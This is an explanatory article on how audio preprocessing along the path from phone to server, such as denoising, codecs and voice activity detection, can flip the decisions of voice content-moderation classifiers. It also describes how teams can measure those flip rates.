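# Robustness of speech classifiers to audio preprocessing in content moderation

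## How speech is moderated, and what happens to the audio first

Voice moderation means monitoring speech on an online service for content that breaks the service's rules, such as harassment, sexual remarks or requests for personal information. Large services rely for most of this on classifiers, machine-learning models that score a stretch of audio for each kind of violation, because human moderators could not keep up with the volume. On Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, users send 1.1 million hours of voice a day in 28 languages, according to Roblox (2025). Child-safety filters also use classifiers to flag grooming, and some systems estimate from the voice whether the speaker is a child.

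Audio is usually altered between the microphone and the classifier. A phone may cancel echo, an app may even out the loudness, and a server may cut out the pauses. Any such change is called preprocessing. Preprocessing meant to make speech sound better or clearer is called speech enhancement, and the most common kind is denoising, which removes background noise.

Suppose a classifier receives two copies of the same spoken sentence. One is the undegraded, unprocessed recording, called the clean reference. The other has passed through a phone, an app and a network. If the classifier's decision differs between the two copies, the clip is called a flip. A flip is not always a new error, because the decision on the clean reference may itself be wrong. Flips do occur in related systems. *Perceptually Better, Semantically Worse* (2026) measured how often speech enhancement changed a language model's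 interpretation of what a speaker wanted, and some enhancement made such changes more frequent.

### On the device

For example, a player might insult a teammate for ten seconds in a kitchen, with the game's sound playing through the phone's loudspeaker. The microphone picks up the player's voice, the kitchen noise and the game. Echo cancellation subtracts what the loudspeaker is playing, so that the teammate does not hear their own voice come back, and noise suppression reduces the kitchen noise.

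On an Android phone, a calling app first names an "audio source", a label for the purpose of the recording. The phone then applies any processing its maker has assigned to that label in a configuration file, so two phones running the same app can process speech differently. In an example file from the Android Open Source Project, the label for voice communication turns on echo cancellation and noise suppression. For the voice recognition label, Android's compatibility rules require phones to leave noise reduction and automatic level control off by default. A moderation classifier usually gets a copy of the voice chat audio, which is processed for human listeners rather than for speech recognition.

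iPhones leave the choice to the user. Apple's *Use Voice Isolation, Wide Spectrum, or Automatic Mic Mode* describes a Voice Isolation setting that blocks ambient noise, a Wide Spectrum setting that leaves it in, and an Automatic setting that applies Voice Isolation when the user holds the phone to the ear and standard processing on speakerphone. The choice applies to one app and persists there. An app can read the current mode and prompt the user to change it, but an Apple engineer confirmed in *Voice Isolation Suggestions*, a thread on the company's developer forum, that it cannot set the mode. The developer who opened the thread had built a separate denoiser into an app, and complained that it sometimes removed part of the voice. An app like that on a phone with Voice Isolation switched on may denoise the same speech twice.

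When a web app requests that echo cancellation be turned off, the browser treats a plain request as a preference. It tries to comply but may fail without reporting an error. MDN's *MediaTrackConstraints* explains that the browser reports an error only if it cannot meet a request marked "exact". Default settings vary between browsers, as an older Mozilla post warns, but an app can check which settings are in use.

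The next step is level control. *WebRTC Audio Codec and Processing Requirements* (Valin and Bran, 2016) is the standard for WebRTC, the technology that lets browsers and apps carry live calls. It advises software without full control of the microphone to adjust speech automatically towards a fixed level, give or take 6 decibels. A shout and a murmur can then leave the phone at about the same loudness. This can weaken a cue that classifiers use, since voice classification depends on volume and tone as well as words, according to Roblox's *Deploying ML for Voice Safety* (2024). A classifier trained on chat audio that had already gone through level control would be less affected, because volume would have varied less in its training data.

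### Over the network

The app then compresses the clip. Most internet calls use Opus, a codec (a method of compressing and restoring sound). Its specification, *Definition of the Opus Audio Codec* (Valin, Vos and Terriberry, 2012), lists in-game chat among the codec's intended uses. In the release notes for Opus 1.6 (December 2025), the codec's developers wrote that neural speech enhancement has become so common that noisy speech rarely reaches the encoder any more.

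How much survives compression depends on the bitrate. *RTP Payload Format for the Opus Speech and Audio Codec* (Spittka, Vos and Valin, 2015) recommends 16 to 20 kilobits per second for speech with frequencies up to 8 kHz, which takes 256 kilobits per second uncompressed at 16 bits a sample. It recommends 8 to 12 kilobits per second for narrowband speech, which stops at 4 kHz. Opus can change both bitrate and frequency range mid-stream, so a congested network can alter the sound halfway through a sentence. WebRTC software must also support G.711, the old telephone codec, which samples speech 8,000 times a second and so carries nothing above 4 kHz.

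The decoder at the receiving end generates some of the audio itself. When bandwidth is short, Opus can stop transmitting during silence, and the decoder fills the gap with artificial "comfort noise". Decoders also replace lost packets with a plausible continuation of the speech, and since version 1.5 Opus has offered a neural network to do this. Version 1.6 adds another that generates the frequencies between 8 and 20 kHz. Both networks are optional, and not every calling app uses them. When Kat (2026), in *Support for newer features of Opus audio codec*, asked whether the main WebRTC software library would adopt the neural extensions, the developer Jakob Ivarsson replied that there were no immediate plans. The generated high frequencies would make little difference to a classifier that takes audio sampled at 16 kHz, because such audio holds nothing above 8 kHz, but the speech generated to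 replace lost packets falls within the range the classifier receives.

### On the server

The platform decodes the clip and resamples it to the number of samples per second that the classifier requires. Resampling cannot restore what an earlier step removed. For example, a telephone call converted from 8 to 16 kHz has the right format, but the upper half of its frequency range, from 4 to 8 kHz, is empty.

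Voice activity detection then drops stretches of audio judged to contain no speech. Roblox added this step before its own classifier and reported that it made the system markedly more robust, especially for users with noisy microphones, and cut the amount of audio to classify by about 10%. But if the detector mistakes quiet or heavily denoised speech for noise, the classifier never scores those words and they pass by default.

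The remaining speech goes to the classifier in segments. Roblox chose 15-second windows because 75% of utterances in its voice chat are shorter than that. In the Roblox paper *Enhancing Multilingual Voice Toxicity Detection with Speech-Text Alignment*, Liu, Nandwana and colleagues (2024) scored longer clips in successive 15-second pieces and kept the highest score in each category. They had cut the original recordings wherever Opus detected silence. A denoiser that makes pauses quieter could move those cuts and change which words the classifier receives together.

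How much of this chain a moderation team can control depends on where the team works. Some platforms build their own classifier, and others buy one from an outside supplier. Unity's *Taking aim at disruptive behavior in Rogue Company* describes how the game studio Hi-Rez did the latter for its shooter Rogue Company. A few products, including the one in AMD's *Real-Time Moderation with Ctrlvox*, run on the player's own computer, so they don't have to wait for the audio to cross a network. The table assumes that the team works at the platform and has the cooperation of the people who build the calling app. A supplier that receives only finished audio files has less information.

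| Step | Who sets it | Can the moderation team see it? | Can the team switch it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echo cancellation and noise suppression on Android | The phone maker, for the audio source that the app picks | The app can read whether echo cancellation is on, and can log it | Partly: the app can pick another source, or use a switch where the phone has one |
| Microphone mode on iPhone | The user | Yes, if the app logs it | No; the app can only prompt the user |
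| Echo cancellation, noise suppression and level control in a browser | The app asks, the browser decides | Yes, if the app logs it | Usually, through the app |
| Compression | The calling app, within the limits of the network | Yes: codec and bitrate | No, but the app can ask for a higher bitrate |
| Resampling, voice activity detection, segmenting | The platform or its supplier | Yes in-house; otherwise what the supplier discloses | Voice activity detection yes, in-house; the classifier's input format is fixed |

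### Two kinds of classifier

A transcript-based classifier turns speech into text with a speech recogniser and classifies the text, while a direct audio classifier works on the sound itself. A major argument for the direct design is that it avoids the time and expense of transcription, which Roblox judged would be prohibitive for all its voice chat. The other argument is that a transcript discards tone, emphasis and everything else that is not a word.

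Preprocessing can affect a transcript-based classifier only by changing the transcript, and many transcription errors do not change words that matter for classification. Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias*, checked the automatic transcripts of 1,954 English and Spanish clips and found 21% of them inaccurate. When they corrected the transcripts by hand, the text classifiers improved only marginally. One system in their comparison used both the audio and the transcript, so the two designs can be combined.

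Direct classifiers still rely on words. Roblox produced most of its training labels by transcribing speech and running the text through its text filter, so its direct classifier largely learned to reproduce a transcript-based one. Liu and colleagues trained their audio model to bring its representations closer to those of a text model. Its mean average precision on English, a summary of how well it ranks violations above harmless speech, rose from 58% to 63%. Processing that blurs a slur can therefore mislead both transcript-based and direct classifiers, and it can also distort the sound of the voice, which direct classifiers use too.

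### Two direct classifiers

Roblox publishes its classifier for anyone to download. The first version, released in 2024, was trained on 2,374 hours of automatically labelled voice chat. The third, released in 2026, was trained on about 300,000 hours. *Upgrading Our Voice Safety Classifier With 22 New Languages* (2026) reports 250,000 hours with machine-made labels and 29,000 with human labels. Roblox uses human labels as well because labels derived from transcripts miss some of what happens in voice chat, as *Launching More Languages for Our Open-Source Voice Safety Model* (2025) acknowledges.

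Roblox's current model card specifies single-channel audio at 16 kHz, in segments of up to 15 seconds, and the accompanying code discards anything after the first 30 seconds. The model covers 30 languages and scores audio in eight categories: asking for personal information, discrimination, harassment, sexual content, illegal and regulated content, dating and romantic content, profanity, and disruptive audio. All its training audio came from Roblox's voice chat and had passed through Roblox's audio processing, so the model was not trained on speech processed by the systems of others who download it.

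VoiceSHIELD-Small has the narrower job of guarding voice assistants against spoken attacks, such as a caller who poses as an administrator and asks for a password reset. In *VoiceSHIELD-Small*, Ranjan, Sharma and colleagues (2026) took the encoder of OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper, left it unchanged, averaged its output over the length of the clip and trained a small network to classify the average as safe or malicious. Whisper can also produce a transcript, but the classifier does not use it. Voice actors recorded the 6,310 clips in a studio, and the model classified 99.16% of the 947 test clips correctly. Ranjan and colleagues state that they have not characterised how the model performs with background noise, telephone compression or poor microphones. Noise may be a problem, since four of the seven malicious clips that the model missed had significant background noise.

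### From score to decision

A score becomes a decision when the operator sets a threshold, the score above which a clip is flagged. With several categories, one is enough. For the second version of its classifier Roblox used a single threshold *t* for all categories within a language, so that a clip with scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ was flagged if

max(*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ) > *t*.

Preprocessing can therefore cause a harmless clip to be flagged by raising any one score above the threshold, but it clears a flagged clip only if every score above the threshold falls to the threshold or below.

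Roblox sets thresholds that flag 1% of harmless clips. At those thresholds, the third version of its classifier catches 67.9% of violating clips in English, 75.2% in Polish and 29.5% in Czech. These results are for Roblox's own test audio, with no new denoiser added. In production, a second model uses the scores to decide on consequences, starting with a warning. Roblox began with conservative thresholds in production because violations are much rarer in ordinary chat than in the clips that users report.

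The closer a clip's score is to the threshold, the more easily the decision flips. With a threshold of 0.20, a clip that scores 0.90 can stay flagged after a large drop in its score, while a small drop is enough to unflag a clip that scores 0.22. On VoiceSHIELD's test clips, raising the threshold from 0.20 to 0.35 did not change the error rates, which suggests that hardly any clips scored between the two. The share of missed attacks rose from 2.00% at 0.20 to 5.56% at 0.70. (The paper's main results give a slightly higher share at 0.20, 2.33%.) These figures come from studio recordings, and nobody has published equivalent figures for the same clips after a phone call.

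Roblox also calibrated the second version's scores on its own voice chat, so that a score of 0.8 means roughly an 80% chance of a violation. On audio from a different processing chain, 0.8 may correspond to a different probability, and a threshold copied from the model card may flag more or fewer than 1% of harmless clips.

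## Why cleaning audio can change a classifier's answer

Most denoisers turn down the parts of a recording that resemble noise. Some speech also resembles noise, so they can turn that down too, and no denoiser leaves the rest of the speech exactly as it was. Either change can push a classifier's score across its decision threshold.

### How a denoiser works

A denoiser cuts the recording into overlapping frames, each a few hundredths of a second long, and computes how strong the sound is at each frequency in each frame. These values form a grid of time against frequency, called the short-time spectrum. The denoiser estimates a gain between 0 and 1 for each cell, multiplies the cell by that gain, and converts the grid back into sound.

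Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues (2025), in *When De-noising Hurts*, set out these steps for MetricGAN+, a widely used neural denoiser. If |*X*| is the strength of the noisy recording in the cell at time *n* and frequency *k*, and *G* is the gain, the denoised strength is

*Ŝ*(*n*, *k*) = *G*(*n*, *k*) · |*X*(*n*, *k*)|.

The denoiser changes only the strength of each cell. It keeps the noisy recording's phase (the position of the sound wave within its cycle), so a trace of the noise remains even where the strength is correct.

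Denoisers differ in how they choose the gain. MetricGAN+ uses a neural network whose training rewards a high score on PESQ, a quality measure that predicts how listeners would rate the speech. An older rule is simple enough to work by hand. It compares the power *P* in a cell with an estimate *N* of the noise power:

*G* = max(0, 1 − *N*/*P*).

Suppose a player says "you're fat" next to a fan, and the denoiser estimates the fan's noise at 4 units of power per cell. In the vowel, speech adds 100 units, so the total power *P* is 104, the gain is 0.96, and the vowel passes almost unchanged. The "f" is a faint hiss that adds only 1 unit. Fan noise fluctuates, and at that moment it is 2.5 units. The total of 3.5 is below the noise estimate, so the gain is 0 and the "f" disappears. Even with exactly 4 units of fan noise, the gain would be 0.2, making the cell 14 decibels quieter. A speech recogniser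 may then write "you're at", which contains no insult for a text classifier to flag. A neural denoiser also has to distinguish a faint hiss of speech from a faint hiss of noise, though it doesn't follow such a simple rule.

Generative enhancers synthesise new speech that plausibly fits the noisy recording, so they can produce words that nobody spoke or a voice that is not the speaker's. In *PASE*, Rong, Hu and colleagues added noise to 1,000 clips of read speech, ran them through several enhancers and transcribed the output. The word error rate (the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken) was 14.35% for the noisy clips and 9.93% after a conventional, non-generative enhancer. Three earlier generative models raised it to between 30% and 46%. Adobe's commercial Enhance Speech had the best predicted quality, better than the original clean recordings, but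 a word error rate of 21.32%.

Rong and colleagues' own generative model, PASE, reached 7.49%, so generative enhancers don't necessarily make transcripts worse. The comparison probably overstates PASE's advantage, because its training clips were made the same way as the test clips, while the earlier generative models were used as released.

### Speech cues lost with the noise

Denoising puts consonants especially at risk. Many are short bursts, like "p" and "t", or high-frequency hisses, like "f" and "s". Monir, Magron and Serizel (2026) explain in *Time-Frequency Weighted Losses for Phoneme Reconstruction in DNN-Based Speech Enhancement* that these sounds carry more information about the word than a steady vowel does. The usual training objective for a denoiser weights every cell of the spectrogram equally, so removing a short burst adds little to the training error.

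Monir and colleagues trained a denoiser in this way and tested how many speech sounds a recogniser could identify in its output. In white noise, the recogniser identified 34.0% of consonants and 43.7% of vowels. Giving more weight to sudden onsets and to cells where speech and noise compete raised the consonant figure to 36.1%. The noise itself accounts for some of the gap between consonants and vowels, and the study does not report how many sounds the recogniser identified without denoising. *Frequency-Weighted Training Losses for Phoneme-Level DNN-based Speech Enhancement* (2025) also describes bursts and hisses as harder to enhance than other sounds. In heavy noise, bursts and hisses may be all that is left of the speech. In an example from *Evaluating Multichannel Speech Enhancement Algorithms at the Phoneme Scale Across Genders* (2025), noise hides the voice's low frequencies, and only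 the high-frequency bursts are still faintly visible.

A recogniser that has lost these cues often produces a fluent sentence with a different meaning. In *Perceptually Better, Semantically Worse*, the voice command "Book me a train ticket" was transcribed as "We're free to go" after MetricGAN+ denoised the recording. A question about the capital of Kazakhstan became "This is a caption for Justin." A language model then classified the transcripts by what the speaker wanted. It classified 562 commands correctly from the clean recording but wrongly after denoising, and it put 48.4% of those in two catch-all categories, one for greetings and one for odd remarks. The catch-all category of a moderation classifier is "no violation". If moderation follows the same pattern, lost cues will mostly cause missed-harm flips, in which a harmful clip passes after processing.

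Denoising can make speech recognition less accurate even when there is little noise to remove. Chondhekar and colleagues recorded 500 extracts from mock medical consultations, made nine noisy versions of each, and transcribed everything with four recognisers, before and after denoising with MetricGAN+. Denoising raised the word error rate in all 40 combinations of recogniser and noise condition, including by 1.3 to 3.2 percentage points on the recordings without added noise. With hospital noise at a tenth of the power of the speech, the error rate of OpenAI's recogniser Whisper rose from 8.8% to 25.8%. The study tested only one denoiser, and other methods may do better. Chondhekar and colleagues suggest that denoising may remove cues that a modern recogniser could have used despite the noise, or may add distortions that were absent from the recogniser's training data.

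### Artefacts

These distortions are called artefacts, and listeners may hardly notice them. Ochiai, Iwamoto and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Processing Distortions*, measured how much they matter by splitting a denoiser's output into three parts:

output = speech + leftover noise + artefacts.

Artefacts are the parts of the denoised audio that cannot be made by adding together scaled and slightly delayed copies of the original speech and noise. Ochiai and colleagues then made the artefacts and the leftover noise separately louder or quieter and transcribed the results. Reducing the artefacts cut word errors sharply, while reducing the leftover noise made little difference. An earlier paper from the same group, *How bad are artifacts?* (2022), had identified artefacts as the main reason denoising harms recognition. A deleted consonant also counts as an artefact under this definition,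 so the experiments do not separate sounds the denoiser added from sounds it removed.

The effect was large enough to cancel the benefit of denoising. On speech mixed with equally powerful noise, the denoiser raised the PESQ score from 1.21 to 2.00, but the word error rate also rose, from 15.9% to 16.6%. When Ochiai and colleagues mixed some of the noisy recording back in, the artefacts became relatively weaker and the error rate fell to 13.0%, even though the mixture contained more noise than the denoised audio. On real recordings from places such as buses and cafés, the error rate was 28.7% before denoising, 31.7% after it and 22.5% for the mixture.

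Much of the harm comes from a mismatch with the training data. The recogniser in these tests was trained on noisy speech. Another recogniser, trained on the denoiser's output, had an error rate of 12.9% on that output, 22.8% on a second denoiser's output and 30.5% on noisy speech that had not been denoised. Switching a denoiser off or replacing it can therefore raise errors as much as switching one on. This matters for anyone who runs Roblox's classifier on audio from a different processing chain.

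Cleaning audio can affect a direct classifier even when every word stays intact. *Navigating Speech Enhancement for Real-Time MRI* (2026) ran clean recordings of four speakers through three enhancers. The sequence of speech sounds hardly changed (agreement was at least 0.95 out of 1). But a speaker-recognition model rated the similarity between the processed recordings and the originals at only 0.72 to 0.86, where identical recordings would score 1. Predicted speech quality rose in several cases. Listeners might still recognise the speakers, which the study did not test, but a classifier that estimates age or emotion from the voice could give a different answer.

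### Background noise as a clue

A classifier can also learn from the noise itself. If harmful clips in the training data tend to have a certain background noise, the classifier can use that noise to predict the label. It then does well on test clips from the same source without having learned much about speech, but a denoiser removes the noise it depends on.

In *Multiclass Speech Classification Under Noise Disparity*, Amiri, Biswas and colleagues (2026) gave recordings of each of four emotions a different background noise: a kitchen, a park, a meeting room or a cafeteria. When the noise had a tenth of the speech's power, their emotion classifier was right on 94.4% of noisy test clips. On clean versions of the same clips, it was right on 28.2%, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing. A classifier trained on clean speech was right on 59.3% of clean clips, so the task was possible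 without the noise.

Denoising the training data did not solve the problem. When Amiri and colleagues denoised all the clips before training and testing, accuracy was 85.4%, far above the 59.3% achieved from speech alone. The denoised clips must still have carried traces of their backgrounds, or artefacts that differed between backgrounds. When the researchers used a different denoiser at test time, accuracy fell to 61.2%.

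Such shortcuts also occur in unmanipulated data. In *All I Hear is Noise?*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) trained classifiers on only the pauses in five collections of clinical speech. One collection contains speakers with and without dysarthria, a disorder of the muscles used in speech. There, a classifier achieved an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.90 from the pauses and 0.87 from the full recordings. After denoising, the score from the pauses fell to 0.71. In a collection of stuttered speech, a classifier identified the recording location from the pauses with a score of 0.89, which fell to 0.66 after denoising.

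The pattern did not hold in smartphone recordings of people with and without Parkinson's disease. The pauses gave a score of only 0.46, against 0.74 for the full recordings. With another set of acoustic features, denoising the pauses raised the score from 0.52 to 0.87. Some of this variation may be chance, since the dysarthria collection has 15 speakers and the smartphone collection 37, and only a fifth of them were used for testing. Jouaiti and Ma do not claim to have found which sounds the classifiers relied on. Evening out the loudness did not remove the shortcut in the dysarthria recordings, where the pauses still gave a score of 0.92.

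A moderation classifier could learn to associate background noise with harm if most of its harmful training clips came from players with loud game sound in the room. Denoising a harmful clip could then change the classifier's answer from harmful to harmless, even when the words are clear. A transcript-based classifier is much less likely to make this error because transcripts don't include background noise.

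### Whispered speech dropped as silence

Voice activity detection can remove whole phrases, especially whispered ones. The vocal cords do not vibrate during a whisper, so it sounds more like noise than ordinary speech does.

In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) ran the speech recogniser Whisper with Silero, an open-source speech detector. In one setup, Silero only chose where to cut the audio, and Whisper received all of it. In the other, Silero also removed what it classed as silence. The first test used 16 whispered messages from a single speaker, so they repeated it with 107 speakers from the public EARS collection. They also tried another detector, TEN.

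| Word error rate on whispered speech | One speaker | 107 speakers |
|---|---|---|
| All audio sent to the recogniser | 10.1% | 11.5% |
| Silero drops "silence" | 51.4% | 38.3% |
| TEN drops "silence" | 10.7% | 14.4% |

Most of the errors in the one-speaker test were missing words, which made up 44.6% of the words spoken. On ordinary speech in a quiet room, dropping audio barely changed the error rate (8.0%, against 8.3% with all audio sent). A team that tests its detector only on ordinary speech would therefore miss the problem.

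Buying transcription from a supplier still carries the risk. In the one-speaker test, Mansoor and colleagues sent complete recordings to nine commercial services, and three of them, from Zoom and AssemblyAI, left out 26% to 28% of the whispered words. The cause may be speech detection inside the service, which a customer cannot inspect. Whatever the cause, a text classifier never receives the missing words, and a direct classifier misses them too if a detector has already removed the audio.

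### Invented transcripts

A speech recogniser can also write words that nobody said. Whisper generates text one piece at a time, based on the audio and on which words usually follow one another. When the audio contains little or no speech, Whisper relies mostly on the usual word sequences and produces a fluent sentence.

Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, measured how often Whisper writes words for recordings without speech. The large-v3 version did so for 61.9% of 42 clips of room tone, 97.0% of 600 music clips and 89.9% of 1,168 clips of other sounds. Whisper's original software includes checks meant to catch such text, but Zolkepli points out that vLLM, a program many companies use to run models, lacks them.

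How much text a speech recognizer invents depends heavily on its setup. In a smaller test with ten clips of silence and background noise, Mansoor and colleagues got text for all ten from one of OpenAI's hosted versions of Whisper, mostly "you" and "Thank you for watching." OpenAI's streaming version returned nothing. Their own installation produced a stray full stop or "so" for six clips. It produced no text once Silero removed the silence, but that same setting lost the whispered words.

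Invented text can also replace real speech. One installation turned two short Spanish clips into stock phrases such as "Muchas gracias." In *Perceptually Better, Semantically Worse*, "Recommend a movie for me" became "Thank you" after denoising, which looks like the same failure. If the original words were harmful, replacing them with a polite stock phrase changes the classifier's answer from harmful to harmless.

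Invented text can also cause false-flag flips, in which a harmless clip is flagged after processing. Zolkepli cites a 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues, who used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips of speech by people with aphasia, a language disorder. About 1% of the transcripts contained entire invented phrases or sentences, and 38% of those inventions were harmful, for example because they described violence. Inventions were more common for speakers who paused for longer.

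Training a recogniser to return empty transcripts more often can also make it miss real speech. One version of Whisper, adapted to Malay with extra non-speech audio, produced words for only 16.7% of the room-tone clips, but it recovered 41.1% of the phrases that someone had actually spoken, compared with 69.8% for large-v3. Zolkepli got better results by also training on recordings in which someone actually says the stock phrases. The best of these models produced words for 2.4% of the room-tone clips and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases.

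A direct classifier produces no transcript, so it cannot invent text when it scores a clip. It can still learn from invented text if its training labels came from automatic transcripts, as most of the labels for Roblox's classifier did.

### Scores that move across the threshold

Preprocessing can change a classifier's decisions without affecting how well its scores separate harmful from harmless speech. Suppose three harmful clips score 0.91, 0.62 and 0.54, a harmless one scores 0.31, and the threshold for flagging a clip is 0.50. After denoising, the scores are 0.84, 0.52, 0.43 and 0.22. The classifier no longer flags the third harmful clip, although all the harmful clips still score above the harmless one. Lowering the threshold to 0.40 would restore the original decisions. Adjusting the threshold can only fix the problem if harmful clips still score above harmless ones. If the third clip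 had fallen to 0.20, no threshold could separate the two groups.

Lowering a detector's threshold does not always fully compensate for low scores, as Silero's results on whispered speech show. Silero scores 32-millisecond windows, and at its default threshold it classed only 37% of windows in whispered speech as speech, while TEN classed 79%. Silero's scores were low because of the whispering, not because of any processing. When Mansoor and colleagues lowered its threshold to 0.2, the word error rate in the one-speaker test was still 41.1%. Both transcript-based and direct classifiers use thresholds, so shifts in scores can affect either.

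### Telling the causes apart

The same change in the classifier's answer can have more than one cause. A transcript may contain the wrong words because of lost consonants, artefacts or invention, and unremoved echo can lead the recogniser to transcribe the wrong speaker. The table gives a check for each cause, and every check requires a copy of the audio from before the relevant processing step.

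| Cause | Classifiers affected | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Lost speech cues | Both | Listen to both copies and compare transcripts. Consonants or short words are missing or different after processing. |
| Artefacts | Both | Run the denoiser on clean recordings. If scores or transcripts change although the words are still clear to a listener, artefacts are the likely cause. |
| Background noise as a clue | Mainly direct | Score the pauses alone, or swap the backgrounds of harmful and harmless clips. Decisions that follow the background reveal a shortcut. |
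| Speech dropped as silence | Both | Log how many seconds the detector removes, then score the complete recording. Include whispered clips. |
| Invented transcripts | Transcript-based | Transcribe clips without speech, and search ordinary transcripts for stock phrases such as "Thank you for watching." |
| Shifted scores | Both | Compare scores before and after processing. Most have moved in the same direction, and their order is nearly the same. |

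## How to test whether decisions survive processing

A team can measure how often a preprocessing step changes a classifier's decisions by running the classifier on the same recordings with and without the step and counting the clips whose decisions differ. Most of the work is choosing what to compare, ruling out other causes and collecting enough clips.

### Four versions of each clip

The team starts with clean recordings that people have labelled as harmful or harmless. It makes a noisy copy of each by mixing in background sound, such as a fan or a game, at a known level. Then it runs both the original and the copy through the preprocessing, which gives four versions of each recording: clean, clean then processed, noisy, and noisy then processed. The team uses the same classifier and threshold for all four.

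All four versions must come from the same utterance, because nobody says a sentence the same way twice. *Navigating Speech Enhancement for Real-Time MRI* uses noisy speech recorded inside an MRI scanner, and clean recordings of some of the same speakers reading the same sentences in another session. It treats a clean recording as an exact reference only for copies made from that recording, not for the scanner recording.

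| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Clean against clean then processed | The effect of processing when there is no noise to remove |
| Clean against noisy | The effect of noise |
| Clean against noisy then processed | The combined effect of noise and processing |
| Noisy against noisy then processed | Whether processing noisy audio makes decisions better or worse |

Suppose a classifier flags 700 of 1,000 harmful clips when they are clean, 690 when they are clean and then processed, 640 when they are noisy, and 600 when they are noisy and then processed. Of the 100 fewer clips flagged between the first and last conditions, noise accounts for 60 and the denoiser for 40. A team that compared only those two conditions might attribute all 100 to the denoiser.

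To decide whether to deploy the denoiser, a platform should compare the last two versions, because it can choose whether to process noisy audio but cannot choose to receive clean audio from a noisy room. In this example, it should give the classifier the noisy audio. With another denoiser, the opposite choice could be better, since a denoiser that changes some decisions on clean clips may still correct more decisions on noisy ones. If the denoiser runs on everything, its effect on clean clips matters too. If half of the harmful clips arrive clean, the denoiser in the example loses 10 per 1,000 of the clean ones and 40 per 1,000 of the noisy ones, an average of 25 per 1,000.

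Comparing the last two versions does not require a clean reference, so a team can check the results from the artificial mixtures by repeating that comparison on real chat recordings once people have labelled them. In *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems*, Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström (2024) advise testing on audio with microphones, background noise, clip lengths and languages similar to those the system will encounter in use.

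### The flip rate

The flip rate for a noisy or processed version is

flip rate = (clips whose decision differs from the clean decision) / (all valid clips).

A clip is valid if the classifier gave a usable decision on both versions. *Perceptually Better, Semantically Worse* uses this formula and calls it the Output Divergence Rate. It excludes cases in which the language model did not answer with a permitted label, which happened for at most 0.2% of clips in any condition.

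If a speech detector removes a whole clip, the test should count the empty result as a decision to allow the clip. Discarding such results as invalid would leave some of the worst failures out of the flip rate.

In the example, suppose noise and processing together cause the classifier to pass 130 of the 700 harmful clips it had flagged and to flag 30 of the 300 it had passed. The classifier has changed its decision on 160 of the 1,000 clips, a flip rate of 16%, but the share of harmful clips flagged has fallen by only 10 percentage points, from 70% to 60%.

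The 130 clips are missed-harm flips. They make up 13% of all harmful clips, but 18.6% of the 700 that the classifier caught before processing. The choice of denominator matters more for a classifier that already misses many harmful clips. Roblox's classifier catches 29.5% of violating clips in Czech, so even if processing made it miss all of those, missed-harm flips would be only 29.5% of all harmful clips. A team should therefore state which denominator it used.

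### Changes that have other causes

Some classifiers make different decisions on identical audio. To measure this, the team runs the same clean file twice, with caching switched off so that a hosted service cannot return its stored answer. Systems that include a language model need this control most. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that the output of hosted models can vary even at temperature 0, where a model always chooses the most likely next piece of text.

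Variation between identical runs differs a lot from system to system, at least on text tasks. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), two identical runs of GPT-5.4 disagreed on 94 of 1,131 records (8.3%) when choosing studies for a literature review. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested five hosted decision models twice on the same 50 questions. Four gave the same decisions both times, and the fifth changed 4% of them. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a model marked students' answers five times, and about 3% of its verdicts changed at least once. All the changes were in cases with an average score within 0.1 of the threshold.

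If running the same files twice changes 3% of decisions, a 4% flip rate after denoising is weak evidence that the denoiser affected them. Hosted models can also change from month to month, so the team should run all four versions in the same session and log the model's version number.

A denoising tool can also flip a decision through its file handling, for example by resampling the audio or saving it in another format. To control for this, the team can re-encode the clean file by running it through the same software with the denoiser switched off. In *SoundVote*, Bedmutha, Kandepuneni and Chhaglani (2026) took a similar precaution when they tested how pitch shifts and other alterations affected a sound classifier. They saved the unaltered clips through the same steps as the altered ones before classifying them.

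### Why accuracy is not enough

Accuracy can stay almost the same while many individual decisions change. In *Selective Listening*, Sun, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave the audio-language model Qwen2.5-Omni-7B 14,042 written multiple-choice questions, first alone and then with an unrelated sound clip. Accuracy rose from 67.42% to 67.58%, but 16.06% of the answers changed.

| Change after adding the sound | Answers |
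|---|---|
| Right to wrong (damage) | 817 |
| Wrong to right (correction) | 840 |
| Wrong to a different wrong answer | 598 |

Damage and correction almost cancel out in the accuracy figure, while all three kinds of change add to the flip rate:

change in accuracy = (840 − 817) / 14,042 = 0.16%

flip rate = (817 + 840 + 598) / 14,042 = 16.06%.

Random choice does not explain the changes, because the model did not choose its answers at random. Another model, Voxtral-Mini-3B, changed 37.53% of its answers while its accuracy moved by 0.21 points, but it chose partly at random, so some of its answers would probably have changed without the sound. Neither figure predicts a flip rate for moderation, because these questions could be answered without listening, whereas a voice classifier depends on the audio.

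In moderation, processing does damage when it makes the classifier pass a harmful clip it had flagged (a missed-harm flip) or flag a harmless clip it had passed (a false-flag flip). It corrects an error when it makes the classifier flag a harmful clip it had missed or pass a harmless clip it had flagged. The classifier can change from one wrong answer to another only if it also names a category. For example, it might label harassment as profanity in the clean version and as sexual content after processing.

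The team should count how many decisions change from flagged to unflagged, and how many change the other way, separately for harmful and harmless clips. Overall accuracy can't replace these counts, because it stays the same if a denoiser makes the classifier miss 40 more harmful clips and wrongly flag 40 fewer harmless ones.

### Testing whether the difference is chance

A small difference between the noisy and the processed versions may be luck. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the clips on which the two versions received different decisions. Among harmful clips, let *b* be the number that the classifier flags only in the noisy version and *c* the number that it flags only after processing. If processing made no difference on balance, each of these clips would be equally likely to fall into either group, like the toss of a coin. The test statistic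 is

*z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*),

and a value above 1.96 or below −1.96 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

In the example, the noisy version had 640 flagged clips and the processed version 600. Suppose 70 clips were flagged only in the noisy version and 30 only after processing. Then *z* = 40/√100 = 4, and a value at least this large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tests. The other 900 clips do not enter the calculation.

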